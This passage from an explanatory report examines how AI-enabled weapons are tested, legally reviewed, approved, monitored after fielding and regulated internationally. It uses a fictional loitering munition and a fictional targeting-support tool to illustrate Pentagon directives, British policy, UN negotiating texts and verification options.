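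Guidebooks supplement the manual. Manuals state what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information service. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

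The manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983 to assess new weapons independently. Less than six months after the manual came out, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed redundant and non-essential functions for slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

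GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, shows how much smaller the office has become.

| | Before the memo | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapon programmes under oversight | 265 (financial year 2024) | 173 (financial year 2025) |

Some of the 126 posts were vacant. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 were filled, while The Washington Times (2025) counted 82 civilians at the time of the memo. On either count, the new limit of 30 was less than half the civilian workforce at the time. The cuts took months to carry out, and DOT&E issued six layoff notices between June and October 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

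DOT&E now oversees 92 fewer programmes, but the number of programmes per authorised civilian post has still risen from about 2.1 to 3.8. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended. Military Times reports that DOT&E removed others because it decided it no longer needed to oversee them. When a programme leaves the list, its own service must still test it, but DOT&E no longer reviews the test plans.

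Fast-track programmes receive particularly little scrutiny. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier", a route that lets the services skip some of the usual steps in buying a weapon. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to expand its work on these efforts. DOT&E staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

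The staff also said that they now handled more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They have an interest in a larger office, but the staffing figures give their warning some support. Stopping work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO found a risk but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught.

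Hegseth defends the wider policy of speed by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers can die because a useful weapon arrives late. But when a ministry skips a test that would have found a fault, the unit discovers the fault in combat. Accepting more acquisition risk makes more sense for a radio that sometimes drops a call than for a Dunlin that sometimes selects the wrong lorry.

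DOT&E has recovered a little. Cyber and space testing regained staff faster than most other areas, and a new director, Amy Henninger, took office in March 2026. In June the office was still analysing whether its workforce matched its workload, and it had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing. The cuts eliminated two directorates, one of which had handled emerging technologies. The yearly totals do not separate AI-enabled weapons from other programmes, so they do not show how many such weapons have lost independent oversight.

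## Legal review, authorisation and limits on use

A bad test result keeps a weapon out of service only if someone with the power to reject the weapon sees the result and acts on it. Lawyers decide whether the law permits the weapon at all. Senior officials decide whether to develop and field it, and commanders then decide where and when units may use it.

### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty binds the more than 170 states that are parties to the protocol, including Britain, France, Russia and China. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey are not parties, although the Pentagon has required legal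 reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. "New" means new to the state, so a state that buys its first Harpy must review it even though other armies have had the weapon for decades.

The reviewing lawyer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as is the case for blinding lasers. She then asks whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. She judges the weapon by its normal and expected use, because soldiers can misuse any weapon. She can approve it, reject it or attach conditions. For example, she might approve the Dunlin, the fictional loitering munition designed to find and attack rocket launchers, only for use over open farmland and never against people.

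Machine learning makes her second question much harder. Whether a unit can lawfully direct a Dunlin at a launcher depends on how often its recogniser mistakes other lorries for launchers and how many of those lorries are nearby. The lawyer therefore needs test data and assumptions about the place of use, and can't answer from a summary that gives only "96 per cent". If the software keeps learning in the field, her approval may be out of date within a week.

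Decision-support software can count as a means or method of warfare even if it fires nothing. Tally, for example, ranks places for the Dunlin to search. If a unit routinely attacks places from Tally's list after a short check, that procedure is a way of fighting, and a lawyer can ask whether it allows the unit to verify its targets. She can't review every map and spreadsheet, so a workable test is whether the software's output can change what a unit attacks or how much civilian harm it expects. This test would cover Tally but not a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

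### When a change makes a new weapon

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), gives a useful list of changes to look for in a modified weapon. The weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved.

The directive does not quantify "substantially". For legal review, a sensible rule is to treat a changed weapon as new if the change could alter the answer to any question settled in the last review.

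| Change to the Dunlin | New legal review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An equivalent battery from another supplier | No | The change affects neither what the Dunlin attacks nor how long it searches |
| A battery that adds 20 minutes of flight | Yes, a short one | The Dunlin meets more vehicles and relies on older information |
| A recogniser retrained to ignore crane lorries | Yes | It may now confuse launchers with something else |
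| The same software, used over snow | Yes | The earlier evidence came from summer farmland |
| Fuel lorries added as targets | Yes | Many fuel lorries are civilian, while rocket launchers are military by nature |
| Enemy decoys that make civilian lorries look like launchers | Yes | The error rate in the last review no longer holds |

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the recogniser wrongly flags 2 per cent of other lorries, and each monthly update raises that rate by a tenth. The first update raises it to only 2.2 per cent, which hardly seems to justify a new review. After twelve updates the rate is 2% × 1.1¹², or about 6.3 per cent. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the last one they reviewed, rather than with the previous month's.

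A strict rule can delay improvements. If the correction for crane lorries waits months for approval, units may keep using the version that attacks these lorries. The programme office can avoid this by restricting the old version at once, for example by banning searches near building sites, while lawyers and testers examine the new one.

Reviewers also need to know what has changed. Under Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, development teams that use AI must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. These records would help a lawyer trace an update, but someone would still have to send them to the lawyer.

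### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) records. It adds a senior review to the usual legal and purchasing rules. The 2023 rewrite grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a working group to help programmes through the process, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. A programme office works through four questions:

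1. **Does the directive cover the system?** It excludes mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, and anything that is not a weapon system.
2. **Can the weapon select and attack targets by itself in any intended mode?** If not, it is "semi-autonomous" and needs no senior review.
3. **Does an exemption apply?** One covers supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Another covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer might.
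4. **Have the senior officials approved it?** Without an exemption, the weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding.

The two reviews ask for different evidence about the same things.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
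| Human judgement | The design leaves room for it | The displays, training and procedures work in practice |
| Time and place | The design keeps attacks within the commander's limits | Tests support that claim |
| Failures | The design makes unintended attacks unlikely and limits their consequences | The safeguards are in place |
| Testing | A plan for realistic tests | Results, including tests against enemy countermeasures |
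| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver does not extend to the legal review.

The Dunlin would need both approvals because it selects lorries by itself. An operator can call off an attack, but the exemptions for supervised lethal weapons cover only defence. If the manufacturer removed the autonomous mode, so that an operator had to confirm each vehicle, the senior review would no longer apply, even if the operator confirmed every vehicle the recogniser flagged. Programme offices therefore have a reason to describe a weapon as semi-autonomous. As a partial safeguard, the Department of Defense requires them to document why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding.

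The exemptions also depend on how the US military intends to use a weapon, whereas the chair of the UN talks in Geneva considers what the weapon can do. A drone whose software could finish an attack on its own might therefore count as autonomous under the chair's approach but be exempt from senior review in the US.

Tally falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes counting software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one. This definition would cover an agent that launched Dunlins on its own initiative, but not Tally while an officer approves each search.

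Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a more limited change. It argues that people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably. The distinctions matter because these terms determine whether three senior officials review a weapon.

### The 2026 revision and the role of Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews from then on. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted. No revision appears to have become public by late November, so the 2023 version is the latest one available, though the Pentagon may have finished a new one without releasing it.

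According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum keeps commanders at every level personally accountable and requires the update to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. Accountability offers little protection if commanders receive weapons that nobody has tested properly. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if the update sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

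Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the secretary of defense to report and explain any change to the directive within 30 days. The 2025 act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, and the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver. None of these provisions gives Congress a vote on a particular weapon, and the secretary can still rewrite the directive.

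In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft text for the 2027 act that would go further by putting the senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would need a means of stopping an attack and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It supports wider use of the technology, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. The committee draft was not binding, but if enacted it would make the review harder for a later secretary to abandon.

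### Britain's JSP 936

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 obliges it to review new weapons. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre in Shrivenham carry out these reviews. A separate ministry policy, JSP 936, covers AI throughout defence, including software that is not a weapon. It requires project teams to assess ethical risks and keep them under review. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

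Tally would therefore fall under JSP 936 but not under Directive 3000.09. The American directive is stricter about the Dunlin in one respect, because it specifies which officials must approve the weapon and at which two points. A ministry that combined the British scope with the American approvals would cover both systems, though it would have to reserve senior officials' time for the riskiest software. Neither document sets a maximum rate of mistaken attacks.

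### Turning test results into an operational envelope

The operational envelope is the set of conditions in which units may use a weapon. Rules of engagement are orders from a higher command on when units may use force, and they reflect the politics of the campaign and the people nearby as well as the law. A commander can set narrower limits for a mission but shouldn't widen the envelope, because she has no evidence of how the weapon performs outside it.

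Somebody must first decide how much risk to accept. Suppose the command allows at most a 5 per cent chance that a Dunlin will hit a harmless lorry on any flight. No test can supply that number, which is a legal and moral judgement. With the strict threshold from the earlier example, at which the Dunlin mistakes 2 per cent of other lorries for launchers, the risk depends on what is in the search box:

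| Other lorries in the box | Chance of hitting one if the launcher is there | Chance of hitting one if the launcher has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 11% | 18% |
| 20 | 21% | 33% |

The last column is 1 − 0.98ⁿ for *n* lorries. The risk is higher when the launcher has left because the Dunlin can no longer find the right target first. Under the 5 per cent rule, a unit could search a box with four other lorries if it knew the launcher was still there, but only two if the launcher might have gone.

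Even these limits are right only if the true error rate is 2 per cent. If testers saw two false flags among 100 lorries, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 6 per cent. At that rate, a box with one other lorry and no launcher breaks the rule. The programme office would have to test more lorries or confine the Dunlin to places without lorries.

**Area.** The targeting officer's box is two kilometres on each side. If the Dunlin's estimate of its position can be wrong by 200 metres, it could attack a vehicle outside the box while its software places the vehicle inside. The software should therefore permit attacks only in an inner square 1.6 kilometres on each side. This removes 36 per cent of the search area, which may tempt officers to draw bigger boxes, so the envelope also needs a maximum size.

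The present rule allows a launch up to 15 minutes after the last sighting. If the flight takes eight minutes and the search ten, the sighting may be 33 minutes old when the Dunlin attacks. If another lorry enters the box every ten minutes and stays, a box that held two lorries at the sighting will hold about five by then. The time limit should run from the last sighting to the attack, and the Dunlin should stop searching when the limit expires.

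**Target type.** The envelope allows attacks only on lorry-mounted rocket launchers. The rules of engagement might also forbid using a Dunlin against a launcher parked beside a clinic, even though the launcher is a lawful target. The recogniser can't tell a clinic from a barn, so the officer has to check for clinics before launch, and the operator has to watch for people who arrive later.

**Lost communications.** Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its limits to stop or get further input from its operator. A Dunlin cannot get that input while its link is jammed. If it stops searching whenever the link fails, the enemy can protect every launcher with a jammer. If it continues, nobody can call it off when civilians appear on the road. The commander therefore has to decide before launch what it will do if the link fails. She might let it continue for two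 minutes in an area that civilians have left, and otherwise make it climb away and come down in a field that planners have checked.

### Orders written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt argues that commanders could record their choices in "advance control directives" that authorise an autonomous weapon's actions. She models these on the advance care directive, in which a patient states what treatment they would want if they later became unable to decide. Commanders would deliberate beforehand about fights that move too fast for people to follow or last too long for them to stay attentive.

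For the Dunlin, the directive might name the commander and her legal adviser, the search box, the software version, the expected number of other lorries and the action to take if the link fails. It would also state what evidence the commander relied on and when her permission expires. Software could enforce some of the entries, for example by refusing to launch after the expiry time. Investigators would later know what she had authorised, which they couldn't learn from an approval button.

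The medical comparison has two weaknesses. Unlike a patient, who accepts risks to herself, a commander accepts them on behalf of strangers who have not consented. Advance directives have also disappointed many doctors. Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in *Enough* (2004) that people struggle to predict what they will want, and that the document often fails to reach those who make the decision. A commander could likewise fail to foresee the refugees on the road, or her directive could sit in a headquarters file while a new crew launches the weapon. Short expiry times and automatic enforcement would do more to prevent a directive from being missed than to improve the commander's foresight.

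### Watching a weapon after fielding

Department of Defense rules require monitoring after a weapon enters service. The military services, the department's research office and its test office, DOT&E, are responsible for noticing when a change in the design or operating environment calls for new tests. DOT&E also sets standards for collecting data after fielding, but now has far fewer staff to do so.

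Programmes don't always plan for monitoring after deployment. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But engineers should design the equipment and data links for monitoring early, so not knowing whether a project will be monitored is a problem even at that stage.

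A useful log for the Dunlin would contain the software version, the search box, the threshold, the score and image for every vehicle it considered, and the times at which the radio link failed. It would also record who approved the search and what other evidence they had. The unit should store the log on the ground because the Dunlin destroys itself. Logs from flights that attacked nothing are also useful, because they may show that an operator stopped the Dunlin just before it hit a crane lorry.

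Reports of mistaken strikes are far more informative when combined across units. Suppose officials accepted a 5 per cent risk of the Dunlin hitting a harmless lorry on each mission, and five units each fly 20 missions and find that they hit two. If the true risk were 5 per cent, a unit would have about a 26 per cent chance of hitting at least two, so none of them has much reason for alarm. Together, however, the units have hit ten in 100 missions, and the chance of at least ten is only about 3 per cent. The programme office should ground the Dunlin while it investigates. But if analysts recognised only half the mistakes, the office would count five, the number it expected.

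The Senate committee's proposed incident repository is one of the more valuable parts of its draft, provided that crews report honestly. Crews that expect punishment for every near miss will report fewer of them. Investigators could treat prompt reports of honest mistakes leniently, as many aviation authorities do, without excusing recklessness or crimes.

Someone also has to decide how to respond, such as by narrowing the envelope, returning to an earlier software version, suspending all flights or retiring the weapon. The programme office should write the triggers for these responses before fielding, when it has less reason to explain away bad news. When a recogniser is retired, someone should make a final check that no other product still uses it. Otherwise, the confusion with crane lorries could persist in Tally.

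According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, an October letter about Project Agincourt, Hegseth's effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, states that the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and "combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. This could remove useless weapons faster than a paper review. But if units count the vehicles destroyed but not how many of them were harmless, a Dunlin with the loose threshold would look better than a safer one.

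Under American rules, the power to stop a weapon like the Dunlin passes from one person to another.

| Point | Who can stop it | What can weaken that power |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | The reviewing lawyer, by finding that its use would be unlawful | The lawyer works for the department that wants the weapon |
| Before formal development | Any of the three senior officials, by withholding approval | A waiver from the deputy secretary |
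| Operational testing | DOT&E, by rejecting the test plan | DOT&E may not oversee the programme, and it does not decide on fielding |
| Before fielding | Any of the three senior officials | A waiver from the deputy secretary |
| Planning an attack | The commander, by refusing to use the weapon | Pressure from above, or ignorance of its faults |
| During the flight | The operator, by calling off the attack | Jamming or lack of time |
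| After fielding | The service or the secretary of defense, by grounding it; Congress, by refusing money | Missing reports |

If three officials approve a weapon on poor evidence, hundreds of operators may each have to catch the same mistake.

### The AutoPractices toolkit

The fullest collection of practices for all these points is *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that the AutoPractices Project at the University of Southern Denmark published with SIPRI. The project team gathered suggestions through surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields, in every region of the world. Participants then reviewed a map of practices and a draft of the toolkit, and the team revised both.

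The toolkit is about "human agency", meaning people's ability to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects its use. It lists 54 practices under the nine lifecycle stages that Shanahan also uses, plus a group that applies throughout. More than half belong to the four stages from planning to testing. Some participants thought the definition of agency focused on the moment of use, but most of their own suggestions concerned earlier stages.

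Before development, planners should set boundaries on use, decide which risks they will accept and match the degree of human intervention to the risk. They should also decide how long a system can operate before somebody must review or retest it. Commanders should then use the system only in the anticipated conditions, log the targeting process and collect data as an aircraft's "black box" does. Afterwards, reviewers should compare the results with the original risk assessment, decide whether to continue, pause, update or end the system's use, and tell its developers what they found.

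These recommendations are sensible, and the toolkit acknowledges that they reflect its participants' viewpoints. It contains no trial showing that units that adopted a practice made fewer mistakes than units that did not. It marks which elements of agency each practice supports, but these marks are based on judgement rather than measurement. The project also assumes that militaries should strengthen human agency, so its results can't be used as evidence that they should.

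The agreement is also less independent than the number 49 might suggest. The participants named in the toolkit include Shanahan, Wood, Holland Michel, Dorsey, Assaad and PRIO's Reichberg, and Conn belongs to the project team. All seven contributed to other proposals for governing these weapons. The expert suggestions that Nadibaidze published in 2025 came from an earlier stage of the same project. A toolkit recommendation that matches an earlier proposal by one of these people may therefore repeat that proposal rather than confirm it.

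Expert agreement on these practices still has some value, because the participants disagree about much else and many of the practices already exist for other military systems. A ministry can keep logs without waiting for a randomised trial, since logs cost little compared with a weapon and are necessary for measuring anything else. It should ask for more evidence before it counts a practice such as training in "human-AI interaction" as a reason to accept a riskier weapon. Exercises could supply some of that evidence if trained and untrained crews reviewed the same list with errors planted in it.

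### Reviews that outsiders cannot see

One objection to these safeguards is that militaries judge their own weapons in secret. Article 36 does not require a state to publish a review, or even to announce that it has carried one out. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 or which weapons have gone through it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a review was rigorous or a formality.

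A ministry is justified in keeping a weapon's weaknesses secret. If it revealed that Dunlins miss launchers under cloud, the enemy would wait for cloudy days. But this reason doesn't apply to the review procedure, the number of waivers or the reviewers' qualifications. A ministry could publish how many weapons it reviewed in a year, how many it rejected and how many it approved with conditions. A year without rejections could mean that the reviews were lenient, or that engineers had dropped the worst designs after early legal advice. Publishing the number of designs that changed during review would help readers judge which explanation is more likely.

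Inspectors from outside the military can also examine what the public cannot. GAO's audit of the ten AI projects, for example, exposed gaps in monitoring without revealing how an enemy could defeat the systems. According to KJZZ, the audit also found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. GAO could only recommend a remedy. The principles it checked the projects against came from a memo, and the official who directed the audit pointed out that they were not rules.

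An effective auditor would need access to test data and combat logs, a budget the ministry doesn't control, and the right to report to a legislative committee in closed session. Few states give anyone all of these powers over weapons. Where they are missing, a ministry that wants others to trust its reviews could let lawyers and testers from an allied state repeat a sample of them. The ally may also want the weapon fielded quickly, but its reviewers are less likely to have careers or contracts that depend on the weapon's approval.

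## International rules and the pressure to deploy early

Foreign governments know even less about a country's weapon reviews than its own citizens do. A government that can't tell whether a rival is still testing a weapon or has already fielded it may cut short its own tests. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic hold states partly responsible for causing the fear that leads rivals to do this. They derive two duties from the part of just war theory that covers how a state may prepare to fight. A state must test its AI-enabled weapons rigorously before deploying them, and must develop them in ways that don't frighten other states into deploying theirs untested.

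### Why a cautious state might hurry

The second duty is a response to the security dilemma, in which one state invests in its forces, perhaps only to defend itself, and others feel less safe and invest in turn. The dilemma is worst when attackers seem to have the advantage and when nobody can tell whether a state is building offensive or defensive weapons.

Regan and Davidovic expect AI to make both conditions more likely. A drone with a trained recogniser can look the same as one without, because only the software differs. Software also changes so fast that a good estimate of a rival's abilities may soon be out of date. The same model might guide a munition or sort photographs of spare parts. States lack the shared experience that helped the Cold War powers negotiate limits on weapons they both understood. Striking first also looks attractive if forces that operate at machine speed seem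 likely to win before a slower opponent can respond.

Suspicion alone can push a state to deploy a weapon early. Suppose two rival states each have a weapon like the Dunlin that needs another year of tests. The table shows how much one of them loses under each combination of choices, in invented units.

| | Rival finishes testing | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| State finishes testing | 0 | 10 |
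| State fields early | 2 | 2 |

The 2 is the loss from accidents and mistaken attacks with an untested weapon, and the 10 is the loss from facing the rival's weapon without an answer. Both states do best if both wait. But if a state thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival will field early, its average loss from waiting is 10*q*, so it does better to field early once *q* exceeds 20 per cent. If each side wrongly puts the chance at 25 per cent, both will field weapons that neither wanted to field yet. If the feared loss is 40 instead of 10, an estimate just over 5 per cent is enough.

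Reassurance can solve this problem because a state that trusts its rival has no need to hurry out of fear, but it can't stop a state that expects to gain by fielding early. For example, if fielding early against a patient rival brings a state 3 units of advantage, the state comes out 1 unit ahead even if it is certain that the rival will wait. Regan and Davidovic write mainly about fear, and their remedies suit it better than ambition. Hegseth's January order to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed could reflect either motive, and a foreign government has to guess which.

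Their essay argues from incentives and cites no state that dropped tests because of a rival. The cuts at the Pentagon's test office lend the argument some support, since Hegseth wanted weapons delivered faster, but the reason he gave was redundant work, not a foreign threat.

### When automated forces meet

Early deployment can also cause wars to start or spread by accident. In a crisis, software may miss something a person would understand. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. Software would not have accounted for this unless an engineer had thought to include it.

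A rival state may also mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Suppose a Dunlin loses its radio link near a border and destroys a lorry on the other side. The government there can't tell whether a commander chose the target or the software malfunctioned. Regan and Davidovic warn that states may assume hostile intent in such cases because that seems safer.

The danger grows if software on each side responds to the other's attacks. If each system answers every shot with 1.5 shots on average, and each reply takes 20 seconds, the tenth reply comes 3 minutes and 20 seconds after the first shot and contains about 58 shots (1.5¹⁰). If each system answers every shot with 0.8 shots on average, the exchange ends after about five shots in all. Commanders could prevent an escalating exchange by capping how many attacks a weapon may make before it needs new permission.

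Something similar has happened with trading programs. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, and a five-second halt in futures trading in Chicago helped end the fall. Nobody can halt two armies the way an exchange can halt all its traders at once. In a wargame that the RAND Corporation reported in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. One game is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows that experienced people can miss the danger while they are in it.

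### Ways to reassure a rival

The easiest remedy is restrained language. Regan and Davidovic want governments to stop declaring an "AI arms race" or claiming a decisive advantage. In the example above, such claims make a rival more suspicious and increase the loss it fears. But ministers use the same language to deter enemies and win budgets. Regan and Davidovic accept that a state needs to signal some strength, so they are in effect asking governments to tone down these claims.

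They also want states to promise publicly that they will test and review these weapons before using them. They cite the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and describe such commitments as a "costly signal", meaning one that a state with other intentions would find burdensome to send. It's hard to see what burden the principles impose, since a later government can leave them in place and dismiss the people who apply them. Foreign governments probably learned more from the cuts at the Pentagon's test office than from the principles. Test ranges, trained staff and long gaps between a first flight and fielding are better signals because they take money and time.

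States could publish how they test AI without revealing the results, much as the United States describes in general how it reviews weapons but keeps individual reviews secret. Regan and Davidovic also suggest sharing methods for confining a weapon to an area and shutting it down safely. Sharing these methods could make an enemy's weapons more dependable and so more dangerous to fight, a risk they leave each state to weigh. States could sensibly share methods that mainly protect bystanders, such as making a munition come down harmlessly after it loses its communications link, and withhold those that mainly improve its aim.

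Shared definitions, another of their measures, can take years to agree on. According to a United Nations transcript, the UN expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years on its text. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text's definition was only descriptive.

Codes of conduct look more promising if they govern behaviour that both sides can see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other and would signal their manoeuvres. Captains could see whether the other side complied. A similar code could require armed drones to stay a certain distance from another state's warships, whatever software the drones run. Regan and Davidovic propose putting some areas off limits to autonomous systems and pledging to keep AI out of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed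 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check whether the other complies, though neither has much reason to want AI to control that decision.

### What an inspector could check

The last remedy is limited inspection. A state might describe a weapon's general characteristics, or let outsiders watch it operate without showing them its algorithms. The table applies this to the Dunlin and Tally.

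| What the state claims | What an inspector could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The Dunlin flies for 40 minutes at most | The size of its battery and the length of a test flight | Whether the state has larger batteries in store |
| It rejects search boxes over villages | It rejected every box tried during the visit | Whether next week's update will remove the rule |
| It rarely selects the wrong lorry | Thirty clean flights, which are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 per cent | How it performs elsewhere or against decoys |
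| It cannot attack without an operator's approval | The version on display waits for approval | Whether the wartime version will |
| Officers check Tally's list carefully | They did so in front of an inspector | What they do on a busy night |

Claims about hardware are the most reliable because a state needs time and factories to change it. Claims about software are harder to verify, but inspectors could check whether weapons carry the version a state tested without reading the software itself. The state could deposit a cryptographic hash of that version, which is a short code calculated from a file that in practice changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could then compare it with hashes of the software in a random sample of weapons. If 100 of 1,000 Dunlins carried a different version, a sample of 30 would have only about a 4 per cent chance of missing all of them.

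The hash check works only if the computer inside each Dunlin reports its contents accurately. It also shows only what was installed at the time of the check, and engineers could load something else that evening. A matching hash also doesn't show whether the approved version is any good.

Inspectors are unlikely to get much more. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the UN text should not require states to share source code or training data. Even with both, inspectors would struggle to predict how a recogniser would behave over snow, and so would its own testers. It would probably be most useful to combine hardware limits with rules on visible conduct, and to use hashes to support them.

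### The elements agreed in 2026

In September 2026 the UN expert group adopted, by consensus, a set of "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the instrument would be a treaty. The CCW GGE LAWS rolling text of December 2025 shows how the elements fit together, though later negotiations changed several of them.

| Part | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
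|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons and technology that together can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks | The wording turns on what a system "is capable of" |
| Prohibitions | No use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war; no use if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires; no attacks on civilians | Prohibitions remain |
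| Manufacture and transfer | States to refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Removed |
| Restrictions | Limits on target types, time, area and number of attacks; a means of deactivation; no significant change to the mission by the software alone; military objects only | Human control and judgement remain, with measures to put them into practice; the limit on targets had gone by July |
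| Lifecycle | Legal review, including of significant modifications; realistic testing; training; measures against biased data and automation bias | Measures to reduce risk remain, but references to design and development have gone |
| Accountability | A responsible chain of command; effective ways to investigate incidents | Measures on responsibility and accountability remain |

Much of the December draft restates existing law. Forces may not attack civilians with any weapon, so prohibiting such attacks with autonomous weapons adds nothing. The draft's restrictions are more specific. The cap on the number of attacks, for instance, is the kind of limit that would stop two automated forces from repeatedly returning each other's fire. But the draft uses "should" for most of these restrictions and for all its lifecycle measures.

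Before states cut the requirement for weapons to be predictable and explainable, the chair tried to save it. Some delegations had objected that such words were not agreed legal terms, so he added an explanation of what each required, as a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows. According to Human Rights Watch, states also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to the law of war. This excluded human rights law, which governs police forces.

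The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture a day before the group adopted its report. According to the same transcript, some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had. He left the matter for possible negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Armenia had wanted language on transfers and the risk that weapons might end up in other hands.

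In August the ICRC asked states to include its two limits on targets in the text, one protecting people and one protecting objects that are not military by nature. It argued that weapons built to find people could otherwise spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

The Dunlin would meet most of the restrictions in the December draft, since it makes one attack in a small area within 40 minutes. It is harder to judge whether a commander can anticipate and limit its effects when the recogniser mistakes 2 per cent of other lorries for launchers. The draft sets no numerical limits, so two states could disagree about whether the same weapon complies.

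Tally falls outside the definition because it doesn't engage targets. So does any decision-support system whose recommendations need a person to carry them out, even if that person approves each one within seconds. The boundary is less clear when software and weapons work together, because the December draft covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. If Tally could launch Dunlins by itself, then on the chair's reading the combination would probably meet the definition, even if officers approved every launch in practice. A treaty based on these elements would therefore cover some language-model agents that command weapons, but leave those that only rank targets to national rules.

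### The November 2026 Review Conference

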